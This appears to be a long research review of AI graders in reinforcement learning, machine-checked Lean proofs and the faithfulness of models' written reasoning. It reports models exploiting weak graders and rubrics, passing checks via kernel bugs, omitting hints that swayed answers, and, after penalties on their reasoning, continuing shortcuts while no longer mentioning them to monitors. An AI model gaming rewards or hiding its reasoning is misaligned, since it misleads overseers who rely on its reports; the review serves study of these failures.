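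Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones, and found that only 47.6% were actually wrong. The share of these wrong programs did not grow during training, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. They looked like ordinary mistakes specific to each task, so there was probably no general trick for training to reinforce. Zhang limits these findings to models of this size and 400 steps of training. A stronger model may behave differently, since Rajan's newer model produced wrong patches that passed the tests far more often than the older one did.

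### How a grader's error rates change

Most published error rates come from a fixed set of responses, but a model's responses change as it trains. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a grader that worked without reference answers. As the models writing the solutions got stronger, the share of wrong solutions it rejected fell from 68% to 17%. Even if the grader never rejected a correct solution, its J would have fallen from 0.68 to 0.17. The study compared different models, though, so it does not directly show what happens as one model trains.

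*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) follows models through training in a small experiment with a grader that accepted many wrong responses from the start. The share of responses that the grader accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were right fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. A developer who tracked only the acceptance rate would have thought the model had become nearly perfect, even though the share of accepted responses that were right had fallen from about 44% to about 2%.

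Better graders stay reliable for longer during training. Gupta and Joshi report that when a weak grader applied medical marking criteria, the share of newly credited criteria that it credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training. A strong grader showed no such trend. Yet other AI judges, which did not use the criteria, preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of the questions. The criteria must have left out something important, which a more accurate grader can't fix. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a grader's error rates on responses from the model being trained, at the start and end of training.

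### Rewarding reasoning with rubrics

Mang and colleagues wanted to discourage the kinds of invalid reasoning they had catalogued, such as jumps to the right answer. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each training problem, listing what a sound solution must establish, whatever its method. They discarded problems on which Gemini's own answer disagreed with the answer key. Gemini then marked sample solutions from 0 to 10, and the researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model to predict those marks. They used this model's scores, instead of the answer key, as the reward for training another small model.

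The answer-trained model produced both a right answer and valid reasoning in at least one of 1,024 attempts on 26.7% of the 2024 AIME problems, the figure given earlier. Training with the rubric reward raised this to 62.6%. Miracle steps behind right answers fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer solutions having more places for a small slip.

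Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, supplied the marks for training the grader and judged which reasoning was valid in this comparison, so any flaw it overlooks could have survived training and gone uncounted afterwards. Mang and colleagues checked its verdicts against human ones and found no preference for the rubric-trained model. Longer solutions were also slightly less likely to pass, which is evidence against a bias towards length. But the comparison can't separate the benefit of rubrics from the benefit of using Gemini as the teacher. Flawed reasoning also lay behind 17.6% of the correct answers that the trained grader gave full marks.

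Models can also exploit rubrics. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained on rubric scores increasingly claimed that its responses met the rubric when the required derivation or explanation was missing, and the grader could reward the claim. To measure how much these claims had raised the scores, the researchers had a language model regrade the suspicious responses with instructions not to reward a claim alone, and the scores fell. *RubricArmor* (2026) aims to prevent exploitation by repairing defects in the rubrics before training.

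### Training a prover and its grader together

Proofs have no answer key, so Shao and colleagues trained a grader for them. They collected 17,503 contest problems, and mathematicians marked a sample of AI-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The researchers then trained a model, the verifier, to list a proof's faults and predict its mark. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its mark and the mathematicians' mark.

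The verifier could still earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right mark and inventing the faults. So experts also scored the verifier's reports, and the researchers used those scores to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the mark. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The reports' average quality, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 without any loss of accuracy in the marks. However, the verifier had been trained partly to raise the meta-verifier's score.

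The third model, the prover, writes a proof and then assesses it. Its reward is

0.76 × (mark for the proof) + 0.24 × (score for the self-assessment)

The self-assessment scores well if it predicts the verifier's mark and describes the faults accurately. A prover that submits a worthless proof can score 0.24 if its self-assessment rates the proof as worthless, but scores 0 if it rates the proof as perfect. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment scores 1. The prover therefore does best by finding and fixing faults before it submits. However, a flawed proof can also score 1 if the verifier and the self-assessment both wrongly rate it as correct.

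As the prover improves, its errors become harder to spot, and the verifier needs new examples to learn from. Shao and colleagues largely automated the labelling of these examples. The verifier writes many reports on each new proof, and the meta-verifier checks every report that alleges a fault. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the reports that give the lowest mark, the proof gets that mark. If it confirms no faults, the proof is labelled correct. The remaining proofs are discarded or sent to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human labelling. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgment but give no error rate. If the verifier missed a proof's flaws in every report, the proof would enter the training data as correct, and the next verifier would learn to accept those flaws.

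For contests, the trained DeepSeekMath-V2 started with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each proof 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90. Because human experts marked the proofs, these results are good evidence that training against an AI grader can produce valid proofs, at least with this much checking.

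AI graders can still overrate such proofs. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), another DeepSeek model graded DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs for hard olympiad-style problems. The average score was 73.8, which was 11.9 points above the human rating. A stricter scoring rule gave 57.7, which was 4.2 points below the human rating.

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, adapted the method to Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, keeping the reward for the proof but dropping the one for self-assessment. Their system entered the 2026 IMO and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold. It wrote 384 proofs for each problem in the first round, and accepted a proof only if it was graded complete and correct all 16 times.

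Official graders gave full marks for four problems and one point each for the other two, for a total of 30. The system's own graders had estimated about 32, and a separate panel of AI models later gave a similar total. The whole discrepancy came from the two failed problems, so the panel made the same mistake as the graders used in the search. The error was small. If the AI graders gave full marks for the four solved problems, they gave the other two about 4 points out of 14, compared with the official 2.

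Later projects have tried to reduce the labor and time needed to train provers and graders. *ProofVerifier* (2026) trains a grader on labels that several language models agree on, with human audits, and reduces the annotation work more than twelvefold. Errors that the models share could pass into the labels unless the audits catch them. *QED-Nano* (2026), a small prover, was trained on verdicts from GPT-oss-20B because a larger grader would have slowed training. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-oss-20B rejected only 22.8% of the solutions with shuffled steps, though QED-Nano's developers gave it a detailed grading procedure.

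### The choice between a key and a grader

An answer key gives a model little to exploit. Persuasive writing does not change whether an answer matches the key, and rule-based checkers almost never accept one that doesn't. Huang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned language model was more accurate than a rule-based checker at grading a fixed set of responses but did worse when used in training. According to Gupta and Joshi, its rewards diverged from true accuracy after about 450 steps. But an answer key also rewards right answers with invalid reasoning. Mang and colleagues found such reasoning behind 38% of their answer-trained model's right answers.

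An AI grader can penalise such reasoning, and for proofs there may be no alternative. The drop in miracle steps supports training on a grader's verdicts, and the human marks for DeepSeekMath-V2 and Nemotron are more convincing evidence. But models also learn to score higher without reasoning better. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of step scorers in which rephrasing a model's responses removed 43% of the reward it had gained in training. In another study, models trained against graders that reason before judging produced text that also fooled the stronger grader the researchers used as their standard. Rewarding the written reasoning may also make it a less reliable record of how the model reached its answer.

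Agrawal and colleagues' VeriGate combines the two, using the answer key whenever some responses in a group are right and others wrong, and the step scorer only when every response fails. The small model then solved 41.6% of MATH-500, compared with 39.8% with the key alone, and the collapse on GSM8K did not occur. But VeriGate still rewards every right answer according to the key, so it does not discourage lucky ones.

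Some problems allow a reward that depends on the reasoning and that the model can't win by persuading the grader. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to check each step of a formal proof and rewards the model based on the results. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) applies formal verification to logic problems whose premises are given in both ordinary language and formal notation. Both methods need a formal version of the problem, which most work does not have.

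## What a machine-checked proof settles

A proof checker such as Lean checks that every step of a formal proof follows by fixed rules. No other automated check in common use covers a whole argument this way. If the proof passes, the formal statement is almost certainly true, but people usually want to know whether a claim in ordinary language is true, and the formal statement may not mean the same thing.

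### How a proof checker works

The idea is about a century old. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) recounts how David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier ones. If the list contains A and "if A, then B", the next line may be B. Checking such a list takes patience but no insight. Mathematicians adopted the definition but kept writing proofs in ordinary prose. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that prose proofs skip obvious steps, while Lean requires every step.

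One of the flawed solutions described earlier tested n = 1, 2 and 3 and concluded that n² + n is always even. Here is a Lean proof of that fact:

```
import Mathlib

theorem always_even (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n^2 + n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ k ih =>
    have h : (k + 1)^2 + (k + 1) = (k^2 + k) + 2 * (k + 1) := by ring
    rw [h]
    exact dvd_add ih (dvd_mul_right 2 (k + 1))
```

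The line that begins with "theorem" is the formal statement that 2 divides n² + n for every natural number n. The rest is a proof by induction, first for zero and then for k + 1, assuming that the claim holds for k (the assumption labelled "ih"). The line labelled "h" shows that going from k to k + 1 increases the value of n² + n by 2(k + 1). Since 2 divides both the old value and the increase, it divides the new value.

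In Lean, "simp" and "ring" call programs that do routine algebra. Lean expands the whole proof into full detail, and a small program called the kernel checks each inference. If "ring" mistakenly produced a false equation, the kernel would reject it. The check doesn't depend on the author's honesty or skill either. A weak prover may fail to find a proof, but persuasive writing can't get a false theorem past a sound kernel. Anyone who doubts one copy of the kernel can export the proof and check it with separate software, as Lean's creator points out (de Moura (2026), in *Lean*).

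### Bugs and extra axioms

Kernels do have bugs. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed one that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, even a contradiction (Lean, 2026). A separate checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, showed that a single proof could exploit both the Lean bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Release notes for a later version of Lean list more kernel bugs, some of which could make the standard checking tool accept an invalid proof unless a second checker also examined it.

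An honest author is very unlikely to hit such a bug by accident, but a model in training is more likely to, because training reinforces whatever passes. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean in which a search command left a gap in a proof and suppressed the warning. At least three proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 appeared to pass this way, although the kernel had never checked them.

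A proof can also rest on something that nobody has proved. Lean lets a user declare any statement as an axiom and use it in a proof, and it has a placeholder, "sorry", for missing proofs. Another shortcut accepts the output of compiled code, so the proof is only as reliable as the whole compiler. These problems are easy to detect. One Lean command lists the axioms behind a proof, and the tool comparator accepts a proof only if all its axioms are on a short approved list.

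### A theorem about nothing

It is much harder to detect that a formal statement differs from the intended one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found an example in an early version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. The original problem concerns an infinite sequence of the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period N, where N is greater than 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that at least n finite words have a certain property in relation to the sequence.

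The formal version had to express that N is the minimal period. It did so with this condition on the sequence W:

for every N′ < N, W does not repeat with period N′

But N′ can be 0, and shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged, so every sequence repeats with period 0. No sequence satisfies the condition, so the theorem is true whatever it concludes about such sequences. A prover can prove it by pointing out the contradiction, without considering the finite words. The kernel would be right to accept this proof, and it would accept much the same proof if the theorem ended with 0 = 1. Requiring N′ to be greater than 0 repairs the statement.

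A mistranslation can also make a statement false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. The claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This kind of mistake is less dangerous, since no proof of the statement can pass and the failure may prompt someone to look for the cause. When a mistranslation makes a statement too easy, a proof can pass and there is no failure to investigate. The AI system Aristotle proved a weaker version of one of Paul Erdős's problems than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof.

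### An audit of five formal benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such faults in five widely used Lean benchmarks. Developers have copied and edited these benchmarks many times, so the audit covered 13 versions with 10,318 problems, many of them duplicates. The researchers wrote programs that search each formal statement for risky patterns, such as a division whose denominator might be zero. When a program finds such a pattern, it tries to prove that the error cannot occur and reports the pattern if the proof fails. Other programs look for counterexamples or conditions that contradict each other.

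The search produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 are mechanically proven. The rest are warnings, and many are harmless. When a language model reviewed the warnings for one benchmark, it dismissed about a third. Half of the 398 seem to be uses of an axiom or placeholder in ProverBench, where the programs flagged 199 such uses. They flagged none in the other benchmarks. In FormalMath, the largest benchmark, the programs proved 141 faults among 5,560 problems, so at most 2.5% of its problems have a proven fault.

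The true share of faulty statements is probably higher, because a program can't detect when a statement leaves out half of the original question. The researchers found such faults by reading and comparing versions.

| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory conditions | A minimal period that rules out period 0 | Trivially true |
| Missing part of the question | "Prove the inequality and determine when equality occurs" becomes only the inequality | Easier |
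| Missing condition | A claim about 997 points in a plane allows all of them to coincide | False |
| Lean's arithmetic | Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0 | Often a different claim |
| Error in the original problem | A formula for the solutions swaps two variables | False |

The subtraction rule can reverse a result. In one FormalMath problem, M is the set of numbers a² + 1 and N is the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. N contains everything in M as well as the number 1. In the formal version, when b = 2, Lean computes 4 − 8 as 0, so the expression gives 5 instead of 1. The formal N starts at 5, while M still contains 2, so M now contains N instead.

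Judging these statements takes mathematical skill, and auditors can make mistakes too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues fault one linear algebra statement for omitting the condition that a space is finite-dimensional, which they call essential. The theorem holds without it, given the usual axioms, so the omission makes the statement more general but not false. AI models cannot yet replace experts. On 92 problems chosen mostly for their known errors, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real.

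Faulty statements distort scores in both directions. Two AI provers solved none of 20 problems with proven faults. After corrections, one prover solved three of them and the other solved two. On ProofNet, where some statements were too weak, corrections lowered the scores.

### Knowing which statement the proof establishes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, as Live Science reported, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that their solutions can "blow up", reaching infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November the mathematician Terence Tao described a proof by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of blow-up with no outside force, which also has a version that a computer can check. The November theorem is stronger, because zero force is a special case of a smooth force. The September theorem doesn't settle whether blow-up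 can happen without an outside force, although both results could be reported as proofs that Navier–Stokes solutions can blow up.

The September proof also comes as a long paper in ordinary mathematical prose, but the Lean check provides little evidence about that paper's argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* and found that they differ. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the Lean version needs m + 5 and a somewhat different argument. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean proof doesn't verify the paper, not that the paper is wrong. The difference matters mainly to readers who want to reuse the lemma, rather than just the theorem.

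They give a smaller example in which the written proof really is wrong. It claims that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and it incorrectly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the factored form equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to translate the proof into Lean, the model found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might think the written proof was sound.

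Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, which makes perfectly faithful translation impossible in general. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out a careful translation of a particular paper.

Sometimes the formal proof covers less than the paper does. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of some 290 results does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI said only that the code accompanied the papers, but a reader could easily take this to mean that the code proves each paper's main theorem.

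The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles, and few people can have checked more than a fraction of the proof. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, such as typographical mistakes or dropped conditions, but 34 places required noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues used an alternative route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The classification held, so mathematicians had been right to rely on it, even though some of the arguments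 they had accepted were invalid.

The formal statement of the classification is itself hard to check. According to Xena, it depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions from a library that AI wrote, and nobody is known to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. Xena describes Axiom's proof as the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes, because if a faulty definition had left a real simple group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But a definition that let too many groups onto the list would make the theorem easier to prove, and the proof would not reveal the mistake.

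### Checking ordinary prose

Most people who write proofs don't know Lean. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built a system for students in a linear algebra course. It translates each step of a written proof into Lean, tries to prove it, and reports back in ordinary language. Students submitted 137 proofs in 23 study sessions. Experts judged 56 fully correct, 57 wrong in at least one step, and 24 correct but incomplete.

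LeanSide rarely passed a bad proof, but it marked 11 of the 56 correct proofs (20%) as containing an error and another four as incomplete. More than a quarter of the students who had succeeded were therefore told to keep working. One reason is that a valid but unusual step could fail, because the system has to find a Lean proof of each step and it relied on fast models and a library of lemmas for the expected solutions. Another is that students left out details that people take for granted, such as the dimensions of a matrix.

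The more worrying errors came from the translation. The experts found that it changed the meaning of 2% of the correct steps but 22 of the 117 incorrect ones. For example, a student might forget to transpose a matrix, making the step impossible to state in Lean, and the translating model would silently correct it. AI graders of informal proofs do something similar when they fill a gap with their own argument. Guo and colleagues measured the accuracy of step verdicts only on faithful translations, so their figures don't count repaired steps as false acceptances.

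To help students notice such changes, LeanSide translates the Lean statement back into ordinary language without using what the student wrote, so the student can compare the two. Students agreed with the experts on 87% of the faithful translations and 83% of the unfaithful ones. This check works when the user understands the subject, but an overseer who can't follow the original argument will have more trouble seeing that a translation has changed it.

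Automatic translation also limits what a proof check can add to answer grading. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that formalises answers before proving them and has a precision of 84.5%. About 15% of the answers it accepts are therefore wrong, far more than a sound kernel could account for.

### Proofs about programs

According to de Moura, in early 2026 a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression program zlib in Lean, passed its tests, and then proved the code correct for every possible input. Someone still has to define "correct". An obvious requirement is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, but a program that leaves every file unchanged also meets this requirement.

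A machine-checked proof can also show that a rewritten program behaves like the old one. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) gave five models 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small languages with unfamiliar notation. The models first said whether each pair was equivalent and explained why in prose. In a separate task, they wrote a proof that divides the programs into matching parts and states how the variables are related before and after each part. Software then checked each claim and whether it established what the next one needed.

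The models gave the right verdict in 90.6% of 1,000 attempts but produced an acceptable proof in only 56.4%. In 377 cases, a model had the right verdict but no accepted proof. GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B had similar verdict accuracy, at 100% and 97%, but their proofs passed 94% and 40% of the time.

One pair of programs draws a row of the Mandelbrot set, a fractal. The original resets two variables, x and y, at the end of each pixel, while the faster version resets them at the start of the next. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly called the programs equivalent, but its explanation included the false claim that x and y match whenever the main loop begins a new round. In one run, they are (0, 0) in the original at that point and (5, 0) in the faster version. The checker would have rejected this claim. Opus eventually completed a proof with separate cases for the time before the first pixel, between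 pixels and after the last one, and the checker accepted every step.

The gap between verdicts and proofs overstates how often the models reasoned badly. Of the 436 rejected proofs, 170 were not in a readable format, and feedback from the checker raised the overall acceptance rate to about 80%. Verdict accuracy was also a weak test, because every pair was equivalent and a model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100%.

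An accepted proof doesn't always show that the model did the reasoning, either. Models could leave claims unproved for a solver (a program that tests logical formulas) to check. On the 146 tasks where both GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna eventually succeeded, the claims left to the solver covered 7% of the program statements for Sol and 77% for Luna. The solver also follows loops for only a limited number of rounds and represents whole numbers with a fixed number of digits. It could miss a difference that appears only beyond those limits, so these checks are less conclusive than a Lean proof.

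### Work with no formal statement

A proof checker needs a precise statement to check, and much important work has none. There is no agreed formal statement of what makes a historical explanation convincing, a medical treatment advisable or a news summary fair. Many software requests are also too vague. Parts of law, tax and medicine do have written rules, and Guo and colleagues cite systems that check reasoning against them. Such a system might prove that a tax bill follows from the rules and the declared income, but not that the taxpayer declared all of it. Similarly, a proof can show that a scientific conclusion follows from measurements, but not that the measurements are accurate.

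Even a precise statement may be the wrong one to prove. In *Why Correct Answers Are Not Enough*, Yang (2026) imagines an AI system that plans public services for several districts, with a checked proof that no permitted plan costs less. Residents of some districts object that they would have to wait far too long. The proof is valid, but it doesn't address their objection because nobody had made waiting time a requirement. Experts can add a maximum wait and ask for a new proof, but the residents and the authorities have to decide how long that wait should be.

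## Whether written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

Suppose the student who strikes out digits learns that teachers dislike the method. Given 16/64, the student still cancels the sixes mentally, but writes that 16 and 64 are both divisible by 16, so the fraction equals 1/4. Every written step is valid, and a grader would be right to give full marks. But the student will wrongly simplify 16/65 to 1/5, because the method they use hasn't changed.

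The written argument is valid but not faithful, meaning it doesn't show how the student reached the answer. A student who writes "I cancelled the sixes" describes their method faithfully, but the method is invalid.

For a theorem, validity is enough, because a proof is equally good evidence however its author found it. Faithfulness also matters when people want to predict what a model will do next, find out whether it has an unstated aim, or rely on advice they can't check. An AI system might give sound medical reasons for recommending a drug when it chose that drug because the patient had suggested it. If another patient suggested a worse drug, it might give equally plausible reasons for that one. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that, of the 42 recent medical AI papers it reviewed that use written reasoning (often called chain of thought, or CoT), 16 treated it as a way of interpreting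 the model.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes three properties of written reasoning. Reasoning is sufficient if it contains enough to determine the answer, complete if it captures everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. The student's division by 16 is sufficient but not necessary, since the student would have written 1/4 without it.

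### Planting a hint

One way to test whether written reasoning is complete is to add a hint to a question and see if the model's reasoning mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) popularised a version with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned only 25% of the hints that had influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option. If a model switched to that option, Young counted it as influenced by the hint, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. One of the six hints only changed the order of the options, so the main results cover the other five.

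| What the hint told the model | Influenced answers | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question's data gives this as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

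The models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints overall, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. The models were least likely to acknowledge deferring to an expert or to their own earlier answer, the influences most likely to come up when someone asks for advice.

When a response acknowledges a hint, that is good evidence that the hint affected the answer. Not mentioning the hint is only weak evidence that it had no effect, because some influenced responses don't mention it either. The five hints changed the answer in 34% of 29,880 runs. Even if none of the uninfluenced responses mentioned a hint, 14% of the responses that didn't mention one would still have been influenced.

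Some answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint, in which case the model had nothing to acknowledge. Reordering the options moved the answer to the target in 186 of 5,976 runs, which gives a rough idea of how often this happened. If 186 of the 650 influenced answers in the table's first row changed for such reasons, the models acknowledged the hint in about half of the rest, which is still low.

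The results also depend on the AI grader. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses, which rated 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6% of them as faithful. For the model Qwen3.5-27B, Young's two classifiers gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. An acknowledgment rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the exact hints and the grader's instructions.

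What an overseer learns also depends on which text they see. In a rougher keyword search, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces, compared with 28.6% of their final responses. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning traces and in none of its responses. Young describes this as suppression, but a short answer to a multiple-choice question may simply leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who saw only the response would usually not learn about the hint.

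### Editing a step

To test whether written reasoning is necessary for an answer, researchers change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes too. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave models a list of facts about invented words and a question that required chaining together two to six of those facts. The models had to write down the word they reached at each step. The researchers then replaced one of these words with another and let the model continue. In 88.2% of cases, Qwen3-4B switched to the answer that the new word implied.

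That could happen because the model rereads its altered text, even if it would not have relied on the original step. So the researchers also left the text unchanged and replaced the model's activations at the chosen word with activations from a run in which that step had led to a different word. This produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they inserted the activations at a random position.

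Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness, especially on the shortest chains, where the two tests differed by 20.2 points. But replacing the activations for the original fact in the prompt changed the answer only 83% of the time, so this test doesn't always work even where it should. Part of the difference between the tests may therefore come from the activation method.

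The written steps clearly matter to Qwen3-4B's answers on this task. The evidence is weaker for Qwen3-1.7B, whose rate on the activation test fell from 68.4% on two-step chains to 29.7% on six-step chains. Both models are small, and looking up invented words is much simpler than most reasoning.

When editing one step in a long chain of reasoning doesn't change the answer, it is hard to tell whether the model used that step. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that intervening on a single step rarely had a meaningful effect, because the model could recover the answer from the other steps. A step can contribute to a model's answer without being necessary, just as a person who double-checks a sum can still get the right total after a mistake in the first attempt.

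### Cutting the reasoning short

If a model can answer correctly after writing only a little of its reasoning, the rest may have played no part in reaching the answer. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) cut off complete solutions to the 500 problems in MATH-500 at nine points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and tried two ways of getting an answer. In the forced version, they added words to the effect of "therefore, the final answer is" and had the model complete the sentence. In the free version, they let the model continue eight times from the cut and counted how many continuations ended in the right answer.

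When forced to answer after 10% of its reasoning, Qwen3-32B was right on 34% of the problems. When it continued freely from the same point, at least six of eight continuations were right on 70% of the problems. Problems that the model could solve reached this six-of-eight threshold, on average, a quarter of the way through the text. Wang and Zhu conclude that the answer is determined before the model can state it and before most of the text is written.

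The free version doesn't support the first of these conclusions, because it lets the model keep reasoning. Qwen3-32B solves 82% of these problems from scratch, so a high success rate after 10% of the text may only mean that it can solve the problem. The wrong forced answers also suggest unfinished work. One problem defines f(x) as 2ˣ and asks for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))), which is 256. The forced answer was 4, an intermediate value in the calculation.

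The forced answers are better evidence, though an abrupt demand for an answer may also disrupt a model that is close to answering. They suggest that Qwen3-32B did not need the last 90% of its text for about a third of the problems. Those problems may have been easy, or the model may have remembered the answers, as with the problems that Mang and colleagues' model could answer without any working. For the other problems, the later text may well have been necessary.

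### A penalty on written reasoning

The tests so far measure faithfulness at one moment, but training can change it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task properly.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes details of a training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any released model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

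If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought shortcuts were becoming less common.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. A model can avoid such a penalty by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them, and training reinforces either.

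OpenAI had found much the same in 2025, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). When researchers penalised one model's reasoning for discussing cheating, the model cheated less but did not stop, and it no longer mentioned cheating in its reasoning. That removes useful evidence, because for one kind of cheating, a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of cases, while one that also read the reasoning caught 95%.

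Step scorers, rubrics and any other rewards for good-looking reasoning create a similar incentive. The model can increase its reward by reasoning better or by writing a better account of what it was going to do anyway. When rubric rewards reduced miracle steps, the written arguments improved, but the model may still have recalled some answers and learned to justify them more convincingly. This does no harm in a proof, but it can be worse than no training at all for an overseer who reads the reasoning to learn what the model is doing.

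Google's comparison suggests that grading only a model's submitted solution, with its working hidden from the grader, would be a partial remedy. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### When a task is too hard to do silently

Following a hint takes almost no reasoning, so a model can do it without writing anything down. A commenter on a LessWrong post of *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* argued that Anthropic's results therefore reveal little about harder cases. To deceive its overseers, the commenter argued, a model would have to work out a plan, and if the plan needed enough consecutive steps, the model would have to write them out. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (METR, 2025) makes a related argument. It treats the written reasoning as a scratchpad for work that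 needs memory or planning, rather than as a report on the model's internal reasoning.

Experiments support this. METR modified Anthropic's tests so that using the clue took complex reasoning, and found that models then almost always wrote that reasoning down. METR also describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which a model had to solve a hard question in one science while making its reasoning appear to be about another. Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro both failed to fool a monitor on their own. Wang and Zhu's results also support this, since answers to the easiest problems became recoverable after 13% of the text and answers to the hardest only after 63%.

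But a hard task forces a model to write down only the hard part of its reasoning. A model may need pages to work out a treatment plan and still not mention that it favoured one drug because the patient had asked for it. A decision to take a shortcut can also be simple enough to make without writing it down.

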